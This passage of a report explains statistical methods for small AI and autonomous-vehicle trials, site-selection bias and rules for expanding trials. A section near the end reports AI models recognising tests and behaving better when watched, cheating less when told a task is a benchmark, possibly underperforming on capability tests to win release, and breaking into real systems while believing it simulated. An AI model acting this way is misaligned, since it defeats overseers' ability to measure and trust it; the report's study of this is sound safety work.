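Small trials usually miss rarer harms. If a harm occurs once in 10,000 uses, the chance of seeing it at least once in 1,000 uses is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 9.5%. About nine in ten such trials would end without a case, and a general release that reached a million uses would produce about a hundred cases.

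Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change someone's mind. In one example, a model passes 520 test prompts, the size of the public test set AdvBench. If the model's rate of harmful answers is either 1% or 0.5%, the clean result favours the lower rate by about 14 to 1. If the rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, the result favours the lower one by only 1.3 to 1. Kaur therefore disagrees with critics who consider such tests close to worthless, since the tests give good evidence about common harms, though very little about rare ones.

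Skilled testers can do better than a fixed list of prompts. In Kaur's invented example, an attack succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. One failure of this attack is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts at the 0.1% rate. But like planted fraud, such attacks do little to reveal unknown risks.

### How far a car has to drive

The best-known use of the bound is in Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are at least as safe, a company would need about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years to drive that far. By the end of 2015, Google's cars had covered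 about 1.3 million miles.

That case is the easiest because it allows for no deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, with an expected 96 deaths, to estimate the cars' own death rate to within 20%. Safer cars would have to drive even farther for the same precision.

A bigger fleet of 10,000 cars, driving around the clock, could cover 275 million miles in about six and a half weeks, but that would not be a limited trial. A company can't keep its trial small and also show from miles alone that its cars kill no more people than human drivers do.

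Injuries are easier to study than deaths because they are more common. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2016), Paddock said that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions about safety. This is true of deaths but too pessimistic about injuries. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show a rate at least as low. Tesla reported no injuries in 3.11 million driverless miles, which is slightly too few because the rate could still be as high as about 96 per 100 million. The comparison is also rough because the human figure includes miles on the highways that Tesla's cars avoid.

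Developers can also study even more common events, such as disengagements. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, used 528 disengagements from 51 months of Waymo's tests to predict how far its cars would drive before the next disengagement. Their best estimate was a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles. The prediction is useful for planning tests, but they warn against treating it as a measure of safety. As the cars improve, safety drivers may trust them more and fail more often to take over when they should. A software update could also make the cars more dangerous, and the past trend would not show it.

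### Conservative Bayesian inference

The zero-failure bound doesn't account for anything people knew before the trial. A delivery robot with a simple, thoroughly checked emergency brake gets the same limit as a robot that a student built over a weekend, if both complete 300 trips safely.

Bayesian inference can take earlier knowledge into account. An assessor begins with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it as results come in. But nobody can justify such a detailed prior for a new system, and if the trial has few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior's details.

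In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only the prior beliefs they can defend. For example, an assessor might be 90% confident that a robot fails at most once in 10,000 trips. Many priors fit that statement, and the assessor uses whichever one gives the least confidence in the robot after the trial.

Zhao and colleagues proved that this worst prior contains only two possible failure rates. Suppose the assessor wants to show that the robot fails no more than once in 1,000 trips. If the trial is clean, the worst prior puts the whole 90% at exactly one in 10,000, the highest rate that the assessor's statement allows. It puts the other 10% just above one in 1,000, because a robot that only narrowly misses the standard is the hardest bad robot to expose. Each clean trip then improves the odds that the robot is good:

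odds after *n* trips ≈ odds before × e^((*p* − ε)*n*)

Here *p* is the rate to rule out (0.001) and ε is the rate the assessor already has some confidence in (0.0001). An assessor with 90% prior confidence starts at odds of 9 to 1 and needs about 830 clean trips to reach 19 to 1, or 95% confidence. The zero-failure bound would require about 3,000. An assessor with only 10% prior confidence starts at 1 to 9 and needs about 5,700.

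How far self-driving cars must drive without a death also depends on the assessor's prior confidence in them. An assessor who is 90% confident beforehand that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death to conclude that they are at least as safe. An assessor who is only 10% confident needs 476 million, more than RAND's 275 million.

The method makes conservative assumptions about the details of the prior, but the assessor has to get the 90% right. Simulations can support that figure, and so can proofs that a simple safety system works. Zhao and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to justify prior confidence strong enough for the safety levels people want from cars. Engineers have also been badly wrong after expensive checks, as with the European rocket Ariane 5, where the first version of the control system was certain to destroy the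 rocket.

A small doubt can matter more than the safety claim itself. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, imagine engineers who are 99% sure that a system fails at most once in a billion uses. If they are wrong, it could fail as often as once in a thousand. The chance of an accident on the next use is then at most:

0.99 × 0.000000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001

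That is one in 100,000, about 10,000 times the rate the engineers claimed, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt. Changing the claim to one in a trillion would make almost no difference. Accident-free operation reduces the doubt slowly. If the engineers start with 80% confidence in a rate of one in 100,000, they need about 1,000 accident-free uses before they can put the risk of the next use at one in 10,000. During those uses the risk may be much higher than they claimed, which is a good reason to keep early operation small.

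### Confidence bootstrapping

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, show how quickly a trial can grow on this kind of evidence. They ask how much further a car can drive while the chance of a mishap stays below an agreed level, rather than trying to prove that it meets a lifetime safety target. Each stage without a mishap justifies a larger one, which provides more evidence if it also goes well. They call this "confidence bootstrapping".

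In the simplest version, the assessor starts with a probability *P* that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap. If it does have one, nobody knows how often the fault causes trouble. Let *y* be the chance that a faulty system would have got through all the operation so far without a mishap. The chance of a mishap during the next stage, if that stage is *k* times as long as everything before it, is:

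(1 − *P*) × *y* × (1 − *y*ᵏ) / (*P* + (1 − *P*) × *y*)

The assessor doesn't know *y*, so they use the value that gives the highest risk. A fault that shows up often would probably have done so already, and one that almost never shows up would probably stay hidden in the next stage too, so the riskiest fault is somewhere in between. With *P* at 80% and a next stage three times as long as the testing so far, the riskiest fault had about a 39% chance of appearing already, and the risk of a mishap in the next stage is about 10%.

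The table shows how much prior confidence an assessor needs before each increase.

| Length of next stage, compared with all past operation | Prior confidence needed for a 90% chance of no mishap | Prior confidence needed for a 95% chance of no mishap |
|---|---|---|
| One-fifth | 26% | 50% |
| Equal | 67% | 82% |
| 3 times | 80% | 90% |
| 10 times | 86% | 93% |
| 100 times | 89% | 95% |

An assessor needs much less prior confidence to justify a modest increase in operation than a large one. To justify 100 times as much operation as in the past, the assessor must have been about as confident before the trial as they hope to be after it, so the trial adds almost nothing to their confidence.

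Bishop and colleagues give the example of a test car that drives 10,000 kilometres a month. Before the trial, the assessor is 80% confident that it has at most one accident per 100 million kilometres. At that rate, the risk of an accident would be only 1% even over a hundred months of driving, so the assessor can treat the car as free of dangerous faults for now. The company wants at least a 90% chance of no accident in each stage, so each stage can be three times as long as all the driving before it.

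One car drives for a month. If nothing goes wrong, three cars can drive for the next month, and nine for the month after. The cars have then completed 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 vehicle-months, which supports another 39, or a little over four months of driving for nine cars. The 10% risk applies to each stage, but as long as the approximation holds, the chance that an accident ever happens is only slightly above 20%, because the assessor was 80% sure at the start that the cars were safe.

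A growing fleet sooner exceeds the amount of driving that its safe record supports. Suppose that record supports five times as much future driving. After one safe year, a fleet of constant size can run for five more years, but one that grew steadily from nothing over that year can keep growing for only about another year and a half. In another example, a company runs five vehicles safely for two years in a restricted place such as a mine, then adds ten a month. The period it can be confident about drops to ten months. If it adds only three a month for the first year, the period never falls below about 15 months.

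Even this cautious method can let the use of a program grow very fast. If each month's use can be three times all the use so far, a program that starts with 100 users could have more than a million in its eighth month. The developer would have followed the method correctly, but nobody would have used the program for more than eight months.

The calculation also assumes that uses are independent and that the chance of a mishap stays constant, so a major software update can invalidate the earlier evidence unless the developer can show that the update made the system no less safe. Future conditions must also resemble past ones, which may not be true when a car moves from summer to winter or to another city. Finally, the system must have no mishaps, because a single one disproves the claim that it had no dangerous fault. Bishop and colleagues therefore recommend the method for simple vehicles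 in controlled places, and only for the first stages of cars on public roads.

### When the records lack detail

A careful calculation can still give the wrong answer if the records omit the type of failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a program that checks a car's planned movements and decides whether to allow each one or intervene. The program can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by missing a real danger. A detailed log records which of these happened, while a coarse log records only that the program failed.

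The two logs lead to the same conclusion if there are no failures, but to different conclusions after the first failure. In their example, the assessor begins 90% confident that the program is extremely accurate, and the program then runs without a failure until the assessor is 95% confident that it meets the required standard. The program then fails once, and the assessor asks how many more decisions without a failure would restore that 95% confidence.

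In one result, two assessors both use conservative Bayesian inference, but the one with the detailed log needs about 10 trillion more clean decisions, while the one with the coarse log needs about a thousandth as many. The gap can be infinite, because if the assessor can't rule out that a good program would never make one of the two errors, no amount of clean operation restores confidence after that error occurs.

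This happens because the type of failure is evidence. A good program might sometimes brake unnecessarily but almost never miss a pedestrian. A missed pedestrian would then be strong evidence that the program isn't good. The coarse log records it only as a failure, and the assessor expects occasional failures from a good program. The assessor has chosen the worst prior for the coarse data, but that prior can't make up for the missing detail.

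The trillions come from the very strict target in the example and don't describe any real car. The problem also applies to ordinary trials, such as one where a hospital records "program error" without noting whether the program missed a tumour or raised a false alarm. If that detail is already lost, Salako and Muhammad suggest repeating the calculation for every possible mix of failure types and using the lowest confidence, which takes much more work than recording the type at the time.

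If the program makes the car brake and nobody is hurt, even a detailed log may not show whether the braking prevented a crash or was unnecessary. The developer has to simulate what would have happened without the braking, as it does when a safety driver intervenes, so the failure count depends partly on how accurate the simulation is.

### The chance that the next incident is of a new kind

The bounds so far concern how often a system fails. A developer also wants to know how many kinds of failure the trial hasn't revealed. A simple estimate comes from the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good. According to *STADS* (2018), which applies their method to software testing, Turing developed it while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War.

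Suppose a trial of delivery robots has produced 40 incidents, and staff have sorted them by kind. Some kinds, such as getting stuck on a kerb, have occurred many times, but eight have occurred exactly once. The estimated chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is 8/40, or 20%.

Eight of the 40 incidents were the only one of their kind, so each would have surprised someone who knew only about the other 39. If future incidents resemble past ones, about one in five should also be a surprise. This estimate is rough when there are few incidents. Its typical error is less than 1/√*n* for *n* incidents, but with 40 that could still be up to 16 percentage points.

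The 20% is the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind. If the 40 incidents occurred in 10,000 deliveries, the chance that the next delivery will produce a new kind of incident is about 8 in 10,000. The developer should look at both numbers, because a robot might have very few incidents, most of which could still be of kinds its staff haven't seen before.

A developer who checks the estimate every day and stops as soon as it looks low will tend to stop when it is low by luck. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) solves this with an upper limit that remains valid however often the developer checks. The method works like a gambler betting repeatedly that the chance of a new kind of failure is below some level, say 1%. The gambler wins a little money on every use without a new kind of failure and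 loses a lot on every new kind. If the true chance is above 1%, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting money. If the gambler reaches it, the developer can accept that the chance is below 1%.

With the largest bet allowed, each use without a surprise multiplies the money by 1.01, so 302 such uses in a row reach the target. That is almost the same number as the zero-failure bound requires, but a single surprise would lose 99% of the money. Li and colleagues therefore spread the money over bets of different sizes and starting times, so that early surprises don't ruin the test.

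The researchers tried the method on about 5,000 real sessions in which AI agents wrote code for people. Another AI model identified the failures, which the researchers grouped into 538 kinds. At the start, about 15% of sessions produced a new kind of failure. The method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to confirm that the chance of a new kind had fallen below 10%. A trial with a few hundred sessions would have missed many kinds of failure that customers would soon meet.

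The result also depends on how staff define a kind of failure. If they label every robot accident a "collision", they will soon stop recording new kinds, even if the robots keep hitting people in new ways. Li and colleagues suggest counting a failure as new if the fixes already in place would not have prevented it. This is a good definition because it measures how much repair work is left and is harder to manipulate than a list of broad categories.

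Staff may also not understand a kind of incident that has occurred only once. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate to situations that a system has encountered too few times for anyone to judge how well it handles them. For example, if a robot has crossed an icy pavement only twice, its developer still knows very little about how it will behave in icy weather.

### Delayed, rare and linked harms

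These methods count only harms that appear and are noticed during the trial. In the fialuridine pilot study, 43 patients at first showed no liver damage. The zero-failure bound gives an upper limit of about 7% on the risk, but only for damage that appears within a few weeks. To estimate the risk of delayed harm, a developer should count only the people it has followed long enough for the harm to appear, which for fialuridine would have meant at least 13 weeks. If nobody knows how long the harm takes to appear, the developer can't choose the right period.

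Estimates of new kinds of incident are also limited to what the trial could have encountered. *STADS* compares this to fishing with a net, which can't catch species smaller than its mesh. If a trial of delivery robots runs only in daylight, its incident log provides no information about incidents in the dark. The early log of a refund agent likewise won't include fraudsters who target the agent only once it pays out enough money.

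Even a well-designed trial will probably miss very rare harms. A harm that occurs once in a million uses and costs $10 billion has an average cost of $10,000 per use, but a trial of 1,000 uses would miss it 99.9% of the time. Li and colleagues point out that if there is no limit to how bad a harm could be, no amount of sampling can put a limit on its expected cost. Developers have to deal with these harms in other ways, such as keeping a system away from anything it could damage that badly.

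The uses in a trial are also often less independent than they look. Suppose a diagnostic program reads 300 scans without an error, 100 from each of three makes of scanner. If its mistakes depend mainly on the patient, the upper limit is about 1%. If they depend entirely on the make, the hospital has in effect run only three tests, and the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63%.

AI agents can be even more closely linked because they may all run on the same model. A web page that tricks one copy can trick thousands the same day. In OpenAI's tests the agents also exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the same attack on Hugging Face. Counting each run as an independent test would have greatly overstated the evidence. Kaur raises a related problem. If a model has a policy of behaving well whenever it detects a test, a thousand clean results may all reflect that one policy.

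Doubts about independence can make a longer clean record less convincing. Salako and Muhammad calculated the lowest confidence an assessor could justify when unsure whether the uses were independent. Confidence rose at first as clean results accumulated, but eventually fell back towards zero. A very long clean run may mean that the system is safe, or that easy conditions happened to persist, such as months of dry weather. A developer with 10,000 clean trips on dry roads will therefore learn more from a few hundred trips in the rain than from another 10,000 in dry weather.

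## Whether results from one site hold elsewhere

A failure rate measured at one site predicts the rate at another only if the two sites are alike in the ways that affect failures. Often they aren't, because the features that make a site suitable for a first trial also make it unusual.

### How a trial site differs from later ones

A company with a new delivery robot will probably start in a town with wide pavements and little snow. It will choose shops whose owners are keen on the idea, send its best technicians, and have someone walk behind each robot. Two years later the robots may be working in an icy city, for a shopkeeper who never wanted them and with one technician for the whole district, so the first town's accident rate is a poor guide to the rate there.

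Early trials tend not to include attackers, and they may test an agent alone when it will later have to work with others. Reid and colleagues warn that individually safe agents may not be safe as a group. For example, a refund agent that performed well alone might accept a delivery agent's mistaken report that a parcel never arrived.

Most of these differences make results better in the trial than in later use, but a new version of a system may do better or worse than the one tested. By the time the twentieth hospital installs a diagnostic program, its developer may have retrained it several times, which could make it more accurate overall but less accurate on one make of scanner.

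### Early sites that misled

The best measurement of this problem comes from outside AI. The US company Opower sends households letters that compare their electricity use with their neighbours' and suggest ways to save. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) analyses 111 randomised trials of the letters, covering 8.6 million households. Each trial had a control group that received no letters, so its result was reliable for its own site. Allcott tested how well the results from the first ten sites, with about 508,000 households, predicted those at the next 101.

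The early sites' results predicted the later ones badly. Allcott adjusted the early results in two ways for differences between households, such as whether they had electric heating. The adjusted figures suggested the letters would cut electricity use at the later sites by 1.67% or 1.92%, but the true average was 1.26%. In a national programme, an error of that size would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million. One of the adjustments made the prediction less accurate. Homes with electric heating had saved more at the first sites, and more of the later homes had it, but the later homes saved less.

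This bias could arise without any manipulation. Power companies often sent the first letters to the households that used the most electricity and so had the most to save. Companies in wealthy, environmentally minded areas were more likely to sign up, and their customers responded more. Many investor-owned companies waited for proof that the letters worked, and their customers tended to respond less. Allcott considers it reasonable to begin with the most responsive people when a programme can't reach everyone at once, but it is a mistake to assume that everyone else will respond in the same way.

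In the 1990s, two large trials tested an operation on hardened arteries in the neck. Only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates could take part. The operation did well in the trials, and its use nearly doubled. A later study that Allcott cites found significantly higher death rates at hospitals outside the trials, where some patients might have done better on drugs. An AI developer that sends its best supervisors to the first site similarly risks getting better results there than other sites will.

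The bias can also make a system look less useful than it would be elsewhere. An organisation that volunteers for trials may already have other good programmes, leaving a new one little to improve. An alert for deteriorating patients, for example, might add almost nothing on a ward with excellent nurses but save lives on an understaffed one.

Early results are still useful. Allcott found that randomised results from other sites predicted a site's electricity savings better than a non-randomised study at the site itself, such as a comparison of use before and after the letters. A hospital may therefore learn more from a careful trial at another site than from running a careless one itself.

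### A sepsis model in many hospitals

Hospitals have had this problem on a large scale with an AI system for predicting sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Patients do better if doctors treat sepsis early. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American medical records software company, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported accuracy of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than chance, according to the University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

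Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used sepsis prediction model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals and measured an area under the ROC curve of only 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), despite raising alerts in 18% of all stays. A patient with an alert had about a 12% chance of having sepsis.

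Part of the gap came from what each side counted. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a doctor acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model trained this way learns to predict when doctors will recognise sepsis, and doctors miss some cases. The Michigan researchers used a stricter definition and ignored alerts that came after a doctor had already stepped in. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. But results from other hospitals also varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites evaluations of the same model that range from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

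Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. All four used the same definition of sepsis, and each had first tuned the model on its own past patients. This makes it easier to see how the site affects the results.

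| Health system | Accuracy | Alert score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases | Share of alerted patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site, but a trial in Cleveland alone would have overstated how well it worked in Michigan. The score that triggers an alert matters even more for daily work. With Emory's setting of 37, Michigan would have caught well under 60% of its cases, while Emory's staff would have faced many more false alarms with Michigan's setting of 14.

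The model did worst at the two university hospitals that take the most complicated cases. Their patients tended to develop sepsis later in their stay, when it is harder to predict. Hospital routine also affected the results. The model can't score patients reliably in their first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out anyone who developed sepsis before then. This removed about 10% of sepsis cases at Emory but 30% in Michigan.

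A bad result doesn't always carry over either. The researchers kept the old version running silently beside the new one, and it scored between 0.65 and 0.84 across the four systems. The 0.63 from Michigan in 2021 would have been too low for at least one of them. In the 2026 study, the new model was already live, so its alerts may have prompted doctors to order the tests and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate. The study's results also don't apply to the more than 100 organisations that were still using the original version in August 2025.

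### How much a clean record counts after a move

Suppose a company's cars have driven in city A for years without killing anyone, and it now wants to operate in city B. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) reports that assessors often count either all of the earlier evidence or none of it. Counting all of it can make them overconfident, and discarding it wastes costly testing.

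Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, extended conservative Bayesian inference to two cities, A and B, to work out how much of the driving record from A should count in B. As before, 69 million miles without a death in A are enough to make an assessor with 90% prior confidence 95% sure that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers there. The company then wants the same assurance for B.

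The amount of driving needed in B depends on how sure the assessor is that B is no more dangerous than A. An assessor who is certain needs none, one who is 99% sure needs about 19 million miles without a death, and one who is 80% sure needs about 170 million. That last figure is more than twice what A needed, even though A's record is clean and the assessor thinks B is probably no more dangerous. The same figures apply if A and B are two versions of the software instead of two cities.

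The reason lies in the method's pessimistic assumptions, which for the 80% case come down to three possibilities.

| Possibility | Probability before any driving | Effect of clean miles in A |
|---|---|---|
| The cars are very safe in both cities | 70% | Becomes more likely at first |
| The cars narrowly miss the standard in both cities | 10% | Almost ruled out in the end |
| The cars are nearly perfect in A but narrowly miss the standard in B | 20% | Never ruled out |

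A long clean record in A can rule out the second possibility. That leaves the first and third at odds of 70 to 20, so however far the cars drive in A, confidence in B can't rise above about 78% until they also drive in B.

Past a certain point, further clean miles in A count slightly against B. The third possibility assumes that the cars are safer in A than the first possibility does, so an extremely long clean record fits it a little better. Zhao and colleagues call this the "too good to be true" case. By their formula, the requirement for B falls to a minimum of about 160 million miles once the cars have driven about 360 million clean miles in A. Each further 100 million miles in A then adds about one million to it. This effect is too small to worry most companies, and the 78% ceiling matters much more.

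An assessor who ignored the results from A and judged B from scratch would need only 69 million miles if they were already 90% confident in the cars in B. In this example, the assessor has that confidence only about A. If the evidence behind it, such as tests of a simple emergency brake, applies equally in B, the assessor should say so and include it.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give an example in which one car moves from winter to summer in the same city. The aim is to show that the car fails at most once in 1,000 summer scenarios. For each season, the assessor is 80% confident that the car fails at most once in 10,000 traffic scenarios. The assessor is also 90% confident that the car fails no more often in summer than in winter, partly because difficult conditions make up 9% of summer scenarios and 14% of winter ones.

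With 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter record, the assessor can be 84.4% confident. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises this to 89.9%, and further winter scenarios add little. About 120 extra summer scenarios would raise confidence as much as the 1,000 winter ones. Winter driving can show that the car isn't bad in both seasons, but it can't rule out that the car copes with ice but fails among summer crowds of cyclists.

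The numbers are illustrative, and the method covers a change of setting but not yet a change of software. Both calculations depend on the belief that the new setting is no worse, which is easy to get wrong. Someone might reasonably have expected the sepsis model to do at least as well at a leading university hospital as at a general one.

### AI systems that recognise a test

A frontier model could perform almost perfectly at one site and be unsafe at another, because it may detect that it is being tested and act differently. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that some models can now distinguish evaluation from real use and alter their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

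AI models increasingly let the belief that they are being tested influence their choices. When Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits, it found signs in 43% of the transcripts that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little idea of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

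A model may behave differently in a trial if it can tell that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task that tempts a model to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative, since it comes from one task and a few days' work, but a developer who saw only the 7% would badly underestimate cheating in real use.

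OpenAI found the opposite. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The results apparently depended on what the models thought the test was for. Models succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly inferred that they should respect warnings, but only 23% of the time when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the warnings for a trick. The test cases matched the real ones only approximately.

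OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better test scores tended to do better in real use. Such a test can therefore help a developer choose between two models even when it can't predict how often either will misbehave.

A clean record is also weaker evidence if the model can recognise tests. After 1,000 clean runs, the upper limit on the failure rate is normally about 0.3%. If the model recognised 900 of those runs as tests and behaves differently when it does, only the other 100 provide evidence about ordinary use, and the limit rises to about 3%. The developer may not know which 100 they are. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report accepts that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. The Risk Report also says that a model could deliberately do badly in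 a test of dangerous abilities to improve its chances of release.

An isolated computing environment contains many clues that it is a test, such as a blocked internet connection or a company with no history. A limited trial with real customers has fewer because the work is real, which is a good reason to hold one even after extensive laboratory tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed kinds of failure that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and then restored limited access. But a model in a limited trial may still notice the monitoring and behave better than it would unobserved.

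The confusion can also carry over into real use. In 5% to 24% of the real cases in Hsu and Arnesen's study, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested. In 2026, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems while writing that everything around them was simulated. Developers therefore need to know how a model behaves when it believes it is being tested, because it may behave the same way among real people if it mistakes real use for a test.

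More realistic tests help. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, describes a simulation in which models concluded they were being tested about as often as they do in actual use. For agents, though, another model has to simulate their tools' replies, and an inconsistent reply can reveal the simulation. OpenAI also warns that a setting that seemed real to one generation of models may look obviously artificial to the next.

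### Choosing better sites and repeating the trial

The fairest way to choose sites is to draw them at random from all the places a developer hopes to serve, so that their peculiarities tend to cancel out. If the next site is drawn the same way, the chance that its results will be worse than those from all *n* earlier sites is 1/(*n* + 1), which is one in five after four sites and one in twenty after nineteen.

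Random selection is hard because sites can refuse. When evaluators of a US job-training programme set up under a 1982 law approached 200 centres, only 16 agreed to take part. A developer can instead deliberately choose sites that differ. For a diagnostic program, these might include a rural clinic, a specialist centre and a hospital whose doctors doubt that the program works. The developer should publish the result for each site, since an average would hide a failure at one of them. Variety can't remove every bias. Even with 111 sites, Allcott doubted that anyone could make an unbiased prediction for the whole country, because the sites differed in ways the data did not record.

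Choosing a difficult site can also help. If a robot has worked safely in a crowded, icy city, its developer has more reason to believe that a quiet town will be no worse. In the car example, raising confidence in this from 80% to 99% saves about 150 million miles of driving. But a site is seldom harder in every way. The icy city may have excellent street lighting, so success there is weak evidence that the robot will be safe in a dark village. Difficult sites also put more people at risk, so a developer should normally succeed at an easier one first.

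The developer should repeat part of the trial after each move to a new site or major update. Wong and colleagues advise every hospital that adopts the sepsis model to check it on its own patients. A hospital can often do this in silent mode, at little risk, and use the results to set its own alert score. Silent testing is harder once staff depend on a system. The researchers would have liked to run both versions of the sepsis model silently, but the hospitals needed the alerts to care for patients.

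A repeat trial should be larger when the change is more likely to matter. A new colour for the alert box may need only a brief check, while a retrained model needs much more. A short repeat can rule out only fairly common failures, so for rarer harms the developer still has to rely on the older record and argue that it applies. That argument is weak for frontier models, since each generation can differ greatly from the last. The developer then needs new tests as well as new runs of the old ones, because the newer model may distinguish an old test from real work when its predecessor did not.

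## Rules for expanding, pausing or ending a trial

At the end of each stage, the developer has to decide whether the results justify a wider operating scope. Srivastava allows four decisions: widen the scope, extend the trial, redesign it or stop. A shop testing an AI refund agent, for example, would widen the trial only if it had evidence that the risk at the new scope is acceptable and that the agent brings more benefit there than it costs. The agent has to meet both conditions, however large the profit or low the risk. In one of Srivastava's invented examples, an assistant for support staff is capable and popular but still loses about $160,000 a year.

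The shop should extend the trial if evidence is missing, for instance because too few fraudulent requests arrived to test its checks. It should redesign the trial if the evidence shows that the proposed scope is too risky but a smaller one might work. It should stop if something rules the project out, such as having no legal right to use customers' card data. Extending is the easiest choice because nobody has to admit failure, so the protocol should limit the number of extensions and require the shop to state what evidence it will collect during each one.

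### Why the criteria come first

A developer who chooses the exit criteria after seeing the results can usually find a success. If a shop tracks 20 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of looking good by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. The shop should therefore set the measure, the pass mark and the number of cases before the stage begins, and show them to somebody outside the project. OpenAI did not announce what result would end its preview of GPT-5.6, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the model had passed.

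Checking the data repeatedly causes a similar problem, even with a single measure. Suppose the shop will expand once it has evidence that the agent gets fewer than 5% of refunds wrong. By the zero-failure bound, 59 correct refunds in a row are enough, because an agent with a 5% error rate has only about a 5% chance of getting its first 59 right. But if the shop carries on after each mistake and expands after any run of 59 correct refunds, the same agent has about a 94% chance of passing within its first 1,000 refunds.

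The simplest remedy is to check the results once, after a number of cases fixed in advance. If the shop wants several chances, it can divide the 5% among them. With five attempts at 1% each, every attempt needs 90 correct refunds in a row, and the chance that a bad agent ever passes stays below 5%. The shop can also use a sequential test, such as the betting method for new kinds of failure, which remains valid however often the shop checks the results. Both alternatives usually need more cases than a single check.

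Supervisors should still watch for harm continuously. A false alarm causes the shop some delay, but wrongly passing a bad agent exposes more customers to it.

### Expected loss at the next stage

The refund trial that Srivastava invented passed at 300 cases a day because it was too small to test its checks. His remedy is to calculate the loss at the proposed scope instead of the current one. The expected yearly loss is:

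*L* = *Nq*(1 − *d*)*l*

*N* is the number of cases a year, and *q* is the share that are unsafe attempts, such as fraudulent refund claims. The containment, *d*, is the share of unsafe attempts that the company's checks stop before any money leaves. Each attempt that gets through costs *l*. If the company will accept a yearly loss of at most *A*, it can set *L* equal to *A* and solve for the containment it needs:

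required *d* = 1 − *A*/(*Nql*), or zero if that is negative

In the refund trial, which uses synthetic data, 1% of cases are unsafe attempts. Each one that gets through costs $200, and the company accepts a loss of $300,000 a year. Its staff can review 600 randomly chosen cases a day and recognise 85% of the unsafe attempts they see. The trial handles 300 cases a day, and the company wants to expand it to 1,644.

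| | 300 cases a day | 1,644 cases a day |
|---|---|---|
| Cases a year | 109,500 | 600,060 |
| Expected loss without checks | $219,000 | $1,200,120 |
| Containment needed | 0% | 75% |
| Containment achieved | 85% | 31% |
| Expected loss with checks | $32,850 | $827,820 |

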